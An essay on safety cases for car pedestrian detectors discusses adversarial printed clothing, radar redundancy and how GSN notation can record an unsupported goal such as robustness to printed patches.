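Attacks on pedestrian detectors have been rare so far. That is a reasonable argument for spending more money on fog and darkness, which affect far more people today. But it doesn't show that a detector withstands attacks, and a safety case should state whether it relies on attacks being rare or on the detector withstanding them.

Ordinary clothing can also cause failures, so a safety team can't dismiss the problem by excluding attacks. In Kidd and Spivey's track tests, reflective strips kept two production cars from braking at all. The team therefore needs the clothing goal in any case, and it can use the same track, dummies and cameras to test printed patterns at little extra cost.

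Saboteurs also have simpler options, such as covering a stop sign, as the TIGARS team pointed out. This objection is weaker for printed clothing, because a saboteur has to visit every sign, whereas a single pattern file can be copied and can defeat the same detector in every car that uses it. Even if patterns added nothing to what saboteurs can already do, adversarial robustness would only be less urgent, and the evidence for it would still be missing.

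The most promising objection is that other sensors will catch what the camera misses. Suppose radar misses 10% of pedestrians, and the car brakes whenever either sensor detects someone. If a pattern hides its wearer from the camera completely, the car misses 10% of wearers. Radar therefore limits the miss rate to 10% for any pattern that affects only the camera.

Engineers can test this without printing a patch. They make the software act as if the camera saw an empty road, then drive the car towards a dummy. This lets them measure an ordinary failure rate instead of searching for the worst pattern. If the car stops in all 300 independent trials, they can be 95% confident that it fails to stop in at most about 1% of such cases.

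This works only if the software brakes on radar alone. Many objects reflect radar, and a car that brakes for all of them may often stop needlessly. If the software instead requires the camera to confirm radar detections, a pattern that fools the camera can defeat both. Patterns that shift a box instead of removing it would need a separate test. Engineers also can't multiply the two miss rates to get the combined rate, since Zhao and colleagues warn that a difficult situation is likely to make both channels of a redundant system fail. A pedestrian half hidden by a parked car, for example, is hard for both the camera and the radar to detect.

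Finally, a safety team may reply that attacks belong in the security case. That settles who is responsible for testing them but doesn't ensure that anyone does, and in the SMIRK project nobody tested adversarial patches.

### Four ways to record the gap

A GSN fragment could have the top goal G1, "Pedestrian detection is good enough for emergency braking throughout the ODD". A hollow-headed arrow leads from G1 to the ODD specification. Below G1 is the strategy "Argument over each cause of missed pedestrians", with solid arrows to four more goals. Test reports support three of them, G2 (weather), G3 (sensor faults and wear) and G4 (ordinary clothing).

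The remaining goal, G5, is "No printed pattern up to 40 cm square raises the miss rate above 5% within 22 metres". The author has no adequate evidence for it. Deleting G5 would make the diagram look finished, so the author has to record the gap.

| Way to record it | What a reviewer learns | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Undeveloped goal: G5 with a hollow diamond | The argument needs this claim and has no support for it | Whether anyone has tried to support it, and whether evidence against it exists |
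| Assumption: "No pedestrian carries a pattern that defeats the detector" | The argument relies on this statement | How doubtful it is, especially on later pages that don't repeat it |
| Away goal: G5 with a reference to the security module | Where the supporting argument should be | A different threat model in that module, or no tests at all |
| Recorded counter-argument: evidence against G5, with an arrow to it | Someone has found a specific reason to doubt the claim | How much of the remaining argument depends on G5 |

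Marking the goal as undeveloped is the most honest of the simple options, but the diamond doesn't show why support is missing, so a reader may expect the evidence in the next version. The accompanying text should therefore explain why the goal is open and what would close it.

An assumption is riskier because it lets the argument look complete. SCSC doesn't require the author to repeat it in the argument below, so someone who reads only the pages on fog in a large safety case might miss it. Assumptions suit statements that are probably true and easy to monitor, such as "the camera is correctly focused", but a statement about what strangers will wear is neither.

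According to SCSC, an author who uses an away goal also asserts that the context of the goal in the other module is consistent with the context and assumptions in this one. If the safety team means patches worn by pedestrians and the security team tested stickers on road signs, that assertion is false even if both teams did their work well. A reviewer might not notice, because a module's published interface can leave out detail. The reviewer should open the security module and compare the two threat models line by line.

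The 2021 version of the standard also has a notation for arguments against a claim. A dashed arrow with an open head leads from the counter-evidence to the element it challenges, and a cross marks any element that has been defeated. If the carmaker films its own detector missing the wearer of a 30-centimetre patch in half of all encounters at 15 metres, the film defeats G5. A published attack on a different detector is weaker counter-evidence. The author could record it as a counter-goal, "detectors of this type fail against printed patches", which needs its own supporting argument before it can defeat a claim.

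SCSC warns that a challenge has to point at the right part of the diagram. Suppose an author has left out G5, and a reviewer challenges the fog report because it contains no patches. The fog report may be sound. The dashed arrow should lead to the strategy, which is flawed because it treats weather, faults and ordinary clothing as the only causes of missed pedestrians.

The standard leaves it to expert judgement what happens to G1 once G5 has a cross, and suggests recording the reasons in the accompanying text. It also allows a finished diagram to contain defeated elements or unanswered challenges as doubts the organisation has accepted. This is useful for an adversarial goal, but a team could abuse it by accepting a serious doubt without giving a reason. Some tools can also hide the counter-arguments.

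These forms work best in combination. The author can keep G5 as an undeveloped goal, attach the known counter-evidence to it, and add the supported goals about known patterns and certified patches next to it. The author must then narrow G1, because "throughout the ODD" includes people in patterned coats. Adding "except during attacks" wouldn't help much, since neither the car nor a tester can tell from a coat whether the wearer intends an attack. Limiting G1 to "for the clothing listed in the test plan" makes it less impressive but possible to check.

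Someone also has to accept the remaining risk. In the arrangement Zhao and colleagues describe, the operator of a system with insufficient evidence holds the risk, limits it by restricting how the system operates, and relaxes the restrictions as confidence grows. A lower speed limit would reduce the harm when the detector misses a pedestrian, whatever the cause. But a year without an accident is a poor reason to raise the limit again if no pedestrian wore an adversarial pattern that year.
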